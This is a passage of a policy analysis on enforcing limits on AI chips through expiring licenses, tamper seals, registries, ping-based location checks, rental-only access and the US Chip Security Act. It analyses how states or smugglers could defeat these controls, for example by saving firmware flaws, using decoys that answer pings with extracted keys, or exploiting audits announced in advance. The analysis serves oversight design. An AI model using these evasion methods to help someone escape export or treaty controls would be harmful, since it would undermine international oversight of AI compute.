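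A firmware flaw that a state saves for later can stop working. An issuer that requires regular updates before renewing licenses may fix the flaw without knowing that anyone else has found it. Suppose updates come every three months and each has a 20% chance of removing a given flaw. The flaw then has a 17% chance of surviving two years. A state that starts with three independent flaws has a 42% chance of still having at least one after two years, and a state that starts with ten has an 84% chance.

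Updates don't remove flaws in a chip's circuits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have flaws that nobody can repair, especially if the mechanisms are complex. A simple license check should be less prone to such flaws than a mechanism that classifies what the chip's owner is computing. The only complete remedy for a hardware flaw is to replace the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and a state that had found the flaw would have no reason to hand over its chips.

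### The chip's useful life

If a state starts work only after the cut-off, the chips lose value while it looks for a break. On the estimate that Petrie and Aarne use, a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation's launch. As a simple model, suppose the state loses its licenses just as the next generation comes out, and from then on the value of a locked chip falls in a straight line from $30,000 to zero over 3.9 years:

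| Time until the break works | Value left in each chip | Limit per chip for 10,000 chips | Limit per chip for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready at cut-off | $30,000 | $14,000 | $23,000 |
| One year | $22,300 | $7,800 | $16,800 |
| Two years | $14,600 | $1,700 | $10,700 |
| Three years | $6,900 | Never pays | $4,500 |

A three-year delay would make unlocking unprofitable for the attacker with 10,000 chips, but one with 100,000 could still profit if unlocking were cheap. The Xbox One's start-up code went unbroken for about twelve years, long enough to make any AI chip obsolete, while the protected servers were broken after one to four years. A state that already has an unused break starts in the top row, however long the research took.

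Chips may also keep their value for longer than this model assumes. The RTX 5090 went on sale in 2025 for $1,999. By September 2026, the cheapest ones in the United States cost more than $5,000, according to TweakTown. A month later, after Nvidia had reportedly stopped production, versions made by other companies started at $8,500, Fox and Lion reports. An older chip can become more expensive when demand grows faster than supply. A state could also still use it to run models after it becomes too weak to train the best ones.

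A chip contributes less to a country's position in AI as it ages. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If a state's locked chips equal 10% of that total today, they will equal about 0.8% after three years at that rate. A three-year delay could therefore keep a state from using its chips to compete at the frontier, even if they still sold for as much as they do now.

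### How AI changes the fixed cost

AI systems could make flaws in the licensing software easier to find and exploit. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This evidence concerns software in general, and there are no published results for AI systems attacking a chip's license check.

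Suppose AI reduced the fixed cost in the example from $100 million to $10 million. The per-chip cost limit for 100,000 chips would rise only from $23,000 to $23,900. But an attack on 1,000 chips, which was never worthwhile before, would become worthwhile if the cost per chip were below $14,000. The smallest stock worth unlocking would fall from about 4,200 chips to about 420. Cheaper research would therefore help smugglers and small groups most, because a state with a large stock can already spread the fixed cost over many chips.

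For a state, the number of flaws it holds may matter more than the price of each. If AI let the state afford to keep ten in reserve instead of three, firmware updates would be much less likely to remove them all.

Manufacturers can use the same AI systems to find flaws before they ship a chip. This could give them the advantage, since they have the source code and circuit diagrams and can fix what they find. But a hostile owner can keep the firmware that came with the chip, so the manufacturer has to find its flaws with the AI available before delivery, while the owner can search it with every better model released during the chip's useful life.

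AI would reduce the cost of physical attacks less than the cost of firmware attacks. It might help attackers plan a circuit edit or interpret measurements, but someone would still have to work on each chip. If better software tools eliminated most firmware flaws, the cost of unlocking 100,000 chips would again depend mainly on how many physical changes each chip needed.

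## What can still be enforced once a state controls the chips?

If a state finds an affordable way to unlock its chips, whether others can still hold it to any limits depends mostly on whether it cares about getting caught. A state that wants to appear honest can unlock only as many chips as it can hide. Once it stops hiding them, nobody can check its chips anymore, and other countries can only refuse to supply it with goods and services.

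### Making secret tampering visible

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists three ways to cheat on an agreement that relies on devices built into AI hardware. A state could sabotage the devices during manufacture, move some to a secret data center and tamper with them there, or tamper with them where they are. Inspecting the factory helps against sabotage. Inspectors could use a registry to detect missing chips, and tamper-evident seals to tell which of the remaining chips had been opened.

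Seals and registries are not much use without each other. If a state moves 1,000 of its 100,000 chips to a secret site, an inspector without a registry could find intact seals on the other 99,000 and not know that any chips were missing. An inspector who counts all 100,000 chips but has no seals to check cannot tell whether half of them are unlocked.

A registry gives each chip an identity and tracks it from factory to destruction. Ansari compares this to accounting for nuclear material. Few factories make advanced chips, so registering new chips is practical, but resales are harder to follow. CNAS (2025) suggested requiring companies to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, of every export, re-export and change of ownership. Inspectors would also need to see the remains of broken chips. Otherwise, a state with 100,000 chips could falsely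 report 1% of them as broken each year and move those 1,000 chips to a secret site.

Ansari argues for an IAEA-style standard. A state's laboratories can probably open any chip, so an agreement that depends on tamper-proof hardware may never be possible. But if an attack leaves traces, a state that attacks its own chips risks losing whatever it gains from the agreement. The tools for this standard are also closer to ready. Ansari rates physical inspections as deployable now and chip registries as near-term, while built-in off-switches still need research.

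Nuclear arms control offers precedents. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that under some treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) declared the number, types and locations of the weapons the treaties limited. Each country checked the other's declarations with satellites and on-site inspections, which mostly involved simple measurements.

Seals and inspections are a good model for counting chips but a weaker one for finding out what has happened inside them. A state can unlock a chip through a firmware flaw without breaking a seal. Inspectors could check for this by picking a chip, withholding its license and seeing whether it still runs. However, the state might reinstall the original firmware before they arrive, so the test would work only at short notice.

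### How many chips do inspectors need to check?

Checking a seal doesn't destroy the chip, so inspectors can check far more chips than they could strip and photograph. The formula for finding sabotaged chips also applies to broken seals. If 1% of a state's chips have broken seals, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance is about the same whether the state has 20,000 chips or a million.

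The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose any chip and reach it before anyone swaps it, that the seals record every attack, and that the inventory is complete. Each assumption matters a great deal:

| Situation | Chance that 300 checks find an altered chip |
|---|---|
| 1% of chips altered, all assumptions hold | 95% |
| The seals record only half of the attacks | 78% |
| Only 0.1% of chips altered | 26% |
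| All altered chips are at one of 20 sites, and inspectors visit three | 15% |
| The altered chips are missing from the inventory | 0% |

Advance notice can also undermine audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique of a bill now before Congress, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or sudden, which would give owners time to move the evidence.

False alarms are a problem for honest states. If heat or rough handling breaks 0.1% of the seals, an inspection of 300 chips has a 26% chance of finding at least one broken seal even if nobody has cheated. Inspectors therefore need a second test, such as opening the chip, before they accuse anyone.

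Inspectors also need to find the cheating before the state gets what it wants. At the speeds assumed earlier, 1,000 unlocked chips would take about 300 days to do a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and 10,000 would take about 30 days. The bigger group finishes sooner but is easier to find. If the state has 100,000 chips in total and inspectors check one at random every day, they have about a 95% chance of catching either group before the run ends. For a million chips, they would need ten checks a day. That workload is manageable, though the state would have to accept permanent inspectors.

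### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

Ping-based location verification can check many more chips than inspectors can visit. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. The server measures the round-trip time. Because no signal travels faster than light, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than a certain distance, a researcher says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

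Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

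With several servers, the chip must be where the circles around them overlap. This works only if the servers' recorded positions are right. In a test described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), one of 169 probes measured an impossibly short time because its registered location was wrong. The researchers could discard that measurement because it disagreed with the others.

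CSET published the most thorough assessment of such methods in September 2026. Its researchers compared pings with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other ways to locate chips, such as GPS. Only pings and physical inspections met all four of their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that they had also simulated more than 10 million scenarios. In all of them, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did.

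This result applies only to chips that have moved. A ping cannot detect that someone has unlocked a chip in its permitted data center, so it does not replace the seal checks.

CSET concludes that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. An earlier study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that setting up and running a software-based system for several years would cost less than $1 million. CSET sees the main benefits as leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. Feldgoise called the amount of smuggling those costs would deter "unknowable".

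CSET also warns that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China but too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. The method also cannot show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve a US company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China.

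CSET would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, so that resold chips can be tracked. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, and inspectors would follow up on suspicious results.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs. On November 30, Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. It also said it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs, but gave no start date. Voltgrid News reports that the attestation behind the tool works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which excludes the H100.

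### Decoys and fingerprints

A quick reply to a ping proves only that something with the chip's signing key is nearby. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a well-equipped attacker could extract the key, leave a decoy to answer the pings, and move the real chip elsewhere.

A proposed remedy is to identify each chip by its behavior. The processing units in a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they reach it. This order serves as the chip's fingerprint. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, the method matched 98.8% of single runs to the right chip, and 100% when it used the better of two runs.

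The test takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a serious problem for measuring location. An owner who made the chip run the test 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. The owner could then move the chip from Singapore to Shenzhen without a noticeably slower reply. Tee and Happel recognize this risk and call for adversarial testing. They still need to show that the fingerprints stay stable when a chip gets hotter, ages or moves.

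### What does a missing reply prove?

If a chip doesn't reply to a server's ping, the server cannot confirm the chip's location. The chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or in a data center without an internet connection. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

Suppose smugglers have taken 1,000 of 100,000 chips and none of these reply, while 2% of the other 99,000 are silent for innocent reasons. Then 2,980 chips would be silent, and about a third of them would be smuggled. A list of the silent chips would be useful to investigators but weak evidence against any one owner. If all 500 chips sold to a single company went silent in the same week, the suspicion would be much stronger.

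An issuer could require a valid reply to a location check before each license renewal, so that ignoring the check would eventually disable the chip. Ansari describes a related idea, "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. In a nonce-based scheme, the chip could include its license nonce in the signed reply. If the reply came quickly enough, the landmark server would confirm the location and the issuer would sign a license for that nonce. Owners of isolated data centers would need another way to qualify, such as an inspection.

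This would catch a front company that forwards licenses to chips it has sent abroad. It would also work well with designs that clear the allowance on restart. A smuggler normally has to unplug a chip to ship it, so the chip would arrive in China without a usable license and could not get another from there.

But a decoy could defeat this check without anyone breaking the lock. The chip in China would send its nonce to the decoy in Malaysia in advance. The decoy would reply promptly, signing with the key extracted from that chip, and the issuer would grant a license that works on the chip in China. The attacker would have to extract a key from every chip it moved, so the cost of extraction would limit how many chips it could license this way.

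### When the inspectors leave

Once a state openly breaks an agreement, it can expel the inspectors and ignore the pings. The issuer can stop renewing licenses, but by assumption the state can break the lock.

Other countries could still monitor the state's data centers from outside. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellites and intelligence operations do not need the state's cooperation, although they cannot reliably show in detail what its computers are doing. Heat would be one clue, since 100,000 H100s at full power use about 70 megawatts, before cooling. If infrared images showed a site still giving off that much heat after its licenses had expired, the state had probably unlocked its chips or brought in others.

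Earlier inspections also slow a state down after it expels the inspectors. It can secretly develop an unlocking method on a few smuggled chips, but inspectors may notice if it starts unlocking its registered chips, so it has to leave most of that work until they are gone. In the earlier example, 400 specialists needed a year to unlock 100,000 chips, so half would still be locked after six months. Nuclear experts call the equivalent delay breakout time.

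Even a temporary lock is valuable. At the speeds used above, 100,000 chips could do about ten training runs of 10²⁵ operations each in a month, so the state would lose about ten runs for every month they all stayed locked. But if it can unlock them through a firmware flaw, they may be running again within days.

### What suppliers can refuse

Withholding firmware updates is probably the weakest remaining way to enforce limits, because a chip keeps working with the version it has, and a state that relies on a flaw in an old version would avoid updates anyway.

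Refusing repairs and replacements would hurt more, though slowly. Even if 10% of the chips failed every year and nobody could repair them, 73% would still work after three years. By then they would be close to obsolete for the most advanced training. China's independent repair workshops would probably keep its losses smaller than this.

Stopping new sales matters most. The world's computing power grows so quickly that a state without new chips would soon fall far behind, even if it unlocked every chip it had.

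A threat to stop sales could also discourage the state from breaking the agreement. In an earlier example, having a ready method for unlocking 100,000 chips gained the state $2.3 billion. Suppose the state also expects to buy 50,000 new chips a year, each worth $20,000 more to it than the price. Losing those sales would cost it $1 billion a year, which would exceed the gain from unlocking in a little over two years. The supplier can make this threat only if it is still selling chips to the state.

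This leverage also depends on how badly the state needs foreign chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that H200 sales help ease Chinese companies' shortage of computing power in the short term but do not appear to be changing China's push to build its own chips. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that export controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation. Cutting off sales is therefore likely to be most effective in the first few years, which is roughly when the locked chips are most valuable.

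### Renting the chips instead

All of these difficulties come from handing over the hardware. A cloud company that keeps the chips in its own building and rents out remote access can cut off a customer by closing the account. The customer cannot glitch the chips or edit their circuits, and has no spare licenses to use up. Cloud companies already do this routinely, and Ansari rates it as deployable now.

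But the customer keeps whatever it has already copied out, including finished models, so the company has to recognize a forbidden customer or project early.

A cloud provider has more information about how its chips are used than the issuer of an offline license, because it can see a customer's billing records, power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software can recognize AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Customers can also split a large project among several providers or rent through a front company.

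The location of the building matters too. If the United States lets a company in another country own the chips and rent them out, that country's government could seize them and would then have the same opportunities to attack them as any other owner.

A Chinese company can also rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data center without importing them. New US rules from November 2026 restrict such remote access. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) notes that the rules concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia says it is implementing them worldwide.

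As long as a Chinese company rents American chips, the United States can threaten to cut it off. A complete ban on these rentals would remove that threat and give the company a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips or switch to Chinese ones. Approving some access case by case, with the option to withdraw it later, would preserve more leverage.

| Lever | Adversary | What it enforces | What defeats it |
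|---|---|---|---|
| Seals, registry and random inspections | Covert | Few registered chips unlocked in secret | Unregistered chips, or attacks that leave no trace |
| Location pings | Covert | Registered chips stay in permitted countries | Decoys with extracted keys |
| Licenses that require a valid ping | Covert, or open until the lock breaks | Chips moved elsewhere stop working | Decoys, or a broken lock |
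| Delay while the state breaks the lock | Open | Months or years without the chips | A quick method prepared in advance |
| Withheld firmware | Open | Very little | Keeping the old version |
| Withheld repairs and replacements | Open | A slowly shrinking stock | Local workshops and spare chips |
| No new sales | Open, or covert as a threat | A growing gap in computing power | Domestic chips and smuggling |
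| Renting remote access only | Both | An immediate end to further use | Front companies, models already copied, or seizure by the host country |

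## Does any law or product require renewal, and who would accept it?

As of early December 2026, no country is known to require expiring licenses on AI chips, and no manufacturer is known to sell a chip that needs them. The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which is meant to help officials find smuggled chips but would not make them stop working.

### What the Chip Security Act would do

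Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42 to 0 in March 2026 (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). By July, Senate leaders planned to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no other lawmaker needed to approve adding them to the package. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so the three bills have a good chance of passing, but negotiators had not released the final text by December 4.

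The other two bills would restrict what companies may supply, but wouldn't require locks on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Chip Security Act filed in June for the House defense bill, shows how far that act would go:

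| Measure | Status under Huizenga's text |
|---|---|
| A way to verify whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden country | Commerce Department must require one within a year |
| Location pings | One of several acceptable methods |
| A record of each exported chip's location and user | Optional |
| Protection against tampering and unauthorized use | Commerce must study it and may require it later |
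| Kill switches and geofencing | The act does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Expiring licenses | Not mentioned |

Even location checks by the chip itself would not be compulsory under the act, because Commerce could accept on-site audits instead of pings, or regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. The act also would not direct Commerce to require location checks that need new hardware.

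The clause on kill switches and geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) covers any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, which would almost certainly include an expiring license. The clause establishes only that the act doesn't order Commerce to require such mechanisms. It doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them. Commerce also has to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use", and may later require the ones it finds appropriate. The wording doesn't settle whether that power extends to expiring licenses. An official who wanted them could argue that it does, and a manufacturer could reply that Congress singled out kill switches because it did not want them.

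Even on the most favorable reading, licenses would be years away. If the defense bill becomes law this month, the first rules are due by December 2027. The study of stronger mechanisms is due a year later, and Commerce would then have two years to require any of them, so the requirement might not come until the end of 2030. The original Senate bill, published by the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would have required location verification within 180 days. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

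The study could still be useful for licensing, because Commerce would have to estimate what it costs to defeat each mechanism "at-scale", and nobody has published such an estimate for a chip lock.

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a cosponsor of the act, wants to go further. He plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the license check would come before a chip could connect. This is the closest any current plan in Congress comes to offline licensing, but Foster has not released a text. If the license never expired, a chip would need approval only once, and a front company could activate it in Singapore and then ship it to China.

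### What the industry objects to

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, said that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw, outside the owner's control, that hackers could exploit.

The risk of hacking is a strong objection to a remote off switch, because a hacker who learned the command could shut down chips around the world. It is a weaker objection to an expiring license, which has no such command. A hacker could still attack the issuer's servers, but owners with spare licenses would have time to respond.

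The industry's objections to the Chip Security Act are about tracking. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that location checks could make the chips less secure.

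In November 2026, Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view, saying that its representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so Foster is the only source for the quotation.

Nvidia's later actions support him. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to require location checks of some overseas cloud companies, using its Fleet Intelligence tool, and that these checks will support audits by BIS. So Nvidia evidently considers location checks feasible on at least its newer chips. The association may still be right about other manufacturers, whose chips may lack the necessary features.

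Nvidia has not said that the tool can disable a chip. A cloud company that stopped using it might lose access to future Nvidia products, but nothing suggests that its existing GPUs would stop working.

In September, other industry groups, led by the Information Technology Industry Council, wrote to congressional leaders about Cotton's bill. The council's members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. The groups warned, in a passage quoted by Roll Call, that "merely creating the impression" of growing government control over American technology is harmful. That objection would apply even if the technology worked perfectly. An expiring license would create more than an impression of control, since its purpose is to let someone else decide whether the chip keeps working.

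### New chips and chips already sold

The cost of a mechanism depends heavily on whether it needs new circuits. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that a firmware update for location checks would cost less than $1 million. The 100 to 500 servers that ping the chips would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By contrast, major design changes typically take two to three years, and designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. A manufacturer could spread much of that expense by adding the license circuits to a chip generation it was already designing, but those chips would still arrive years later.

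The law also treats old and new chips differently. Huizenga's main requirement applies when a chip leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries or changes hands within one. It would not apply to 1,000 H100s that a Malaysian company already has and keeps, but it would apply if the company sold them to another Malaysian company after the rules took effect. Commerce could separately check the location of chips already exported.

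Adding an expiring license to a chip already sold would also change what the owner bought. Somebody who paid $30,000 for an H100 expected to use it for as long as it worked. They might demand compensation or refuse the update, and they would have good reason to distrust the next one, even if it only fixed a security flaw. With a new chip, the manufacturer can disclose the license before the sale and lower the price, but American chip companies fear that buyers will choose something else.

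### China's response

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could track their users' location or be shut down remotely. The summons came weeks after the United States had allowed H20 sales to resume, according to CSIS. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors, and China has published no evidence of one.

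Reber's statement followed within days, so he was addressing Chinese customers as well as Congress. But a manufacturer can hardly prove that a chip with 80 billion transistors contains no hidden switch. American proposals for chip locks were enough to raise that suspicion, even though no law required the locks.

China also opposes the bills now before Congress. In July 2026, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains serves nobody's interest. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that the embassy objected to all three bills together, so the statement doesn't show how much more China would object to an expiring license than to a location check.

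### Would buyers switch to domestic chips?

A buyer who expects a cut-off has an obvious reason to prefer a chip without a license. How strong that reason is depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose an American and a Chinese chip both stay useful for four years, and at the start of each year there is a fixed chance that the issuer permanently stops renewing the American chip's license:

| Work per dollar, American compared with Chinese chip | Yearly chance of a cut-off at which the Chinese chip becomes the better buy |
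|---|---|
| 20% more | 7% |
| Twice as much | 26% |
| Five times as much | 54% |

The risk of a cut-off matters most when American and Chinese chips are already comparable, so American chips with expiring licenses would become harder to sell as Chinese chips improve.

The calculation treats each chip separately, but a cut-off would probably stop all of a buyer's licensed chips at about the same time. A company could protect itself by buying both licensed and unlicensed chips. A military might refuse licensed chips at any price, because a cut-off would be most likely in a crisis, when it needed them most. A state confident it could break the lock would worry less about losing its licenses, so the license would deter some honest buyers more than the adversary it was meant to restrain.

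The United States allowed sales of the H200 to China, but Nvidia said the export licenses granted in May 2026 had attracted little interest. In the second quarter, H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Yet high black-market prices for banned Blackwell systems suggest Chinese companies still want Nvidia's best hardware.

Neither fact shows what effect an expiring license would have, because none of these chips has one. Weak demand for the H200 may be due more to its age and to pressure from Beijing. In 2025, after the H20 dispute, news organizations reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid that chip. If the government decides what companies buy, a license gives it another argument for domestic chips but may not change purchases much. CSIS notes that Beijing has used earlier export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chipmakers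 such as Biren and Moore Threads.

The effect could be greater in countries that are friendly to the United States and have a real choice. CSIS expects suppliers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if buyers come to see American chips as politically encumbered. Its main recent comparison is the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered or declined to buy, partly because the United States controls its software. Rising costs were another reason, so the comparison is only moderate evidence that American control drives buyers away. None of the four supplier countries has a company that sells comparable AI chips in volumes close to Nvidia's.

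CSIS also recalls the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encryption chips whose keys the authorities could obtain. Foreign companies responded by advertising alternatives without government access. Encryption customers could easily switch to other suppliers, but a company that wants to train a leading AI model has few other places to get chips.

Buyers may accept a license more readily if it gets them chips they could not otherwise have. A Gulf cloud company that cannot buy unlocked chips might well take licensed ones, but a German company would gain nothing from them because it can already buy unlocked chips. Huizenga's text directs Commerce to recommend any changes that would give exporters more freedom to sell chips with security mechanisms. RAND's 2024 report expressed a similar hope that safer chips could be exempted from export categories.

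### Who should hold the power to refuse?

Even with a discount, governments have another objection, which is that in a trade dispute a foreign issuer could stop any licensed chips their hospitals, banks and armed forces run on. Countries that buy American chips already depend on the United States for replacements and updates, but losing those would harm them only gradually, whereas an expiring license could stop their existing chips within weeks.

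Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that several governments share control, so that no single government could cut off the others. The participants would jointly sign the rules that AI chips enforce. The paper argues that such an agreement could remain stable if states took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously enough. Governments could jointly sign licenses in the same way.

Shared signing leaves the problem of what to do when the signers disagree. Imagine five signers, of which two side with the United States, two side with China and one is neutral. The outcome depends on how many signatures a license needs:

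| Signatures needed | Who can keep a side's chips running | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Two | That side alone | Nobody without that side's help |
| Three | That side and the neutral signer | The rival side and the neutral signer |
| Four | That side, the neutral signer and one rival | The rival side alone |
| Five | Everyone together | Any single signer |

If a license required only two signatures, it would restrain neither side, because each could always license its own chips. If it required four or five, either the United States or China could cut off the other on its own. Requiring three looks best, but the neutral signer would then decide every serious dispute, and both sides would put that country under heavy pressure.

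Mutual dependence might deter both sides from refusing to sign, but only if both have a lot to lose. If only exported chips carried licenses, China could not retaliate against American data centers. Even the much milder measures now before Congress are one-sided, because Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States.

A deadlock over renewing expiring licenses would stop the chips, whereas in many international bodies a deadlock leaves things as they are. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran also made deadlock trigger a penalty. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia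 and China refused to recognize the result. A state could use the same political excuse to reject a decision on chip licenses, but it would also have to break the lock to keep using the chips.

If the signers agreed to let chips keep working during a deadlock, a state that had broken the agreement could keep its chips running by causing one. It would be better to separate changes to the rules from routine renewals. Signers who disagreed about a new limit on training runs could then keep issuing licenses under the old limit. Spare licenses would also give them time to negotiate, though a violator would get the same extra time.

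Joint signing controls who can withhold a license, but it would not assure China that the manufacturer had not given the United States another, secret way to turn the chip off. China would probably want to inspect the design and open some of the chips, and what it learned could also help it bypass the license check.
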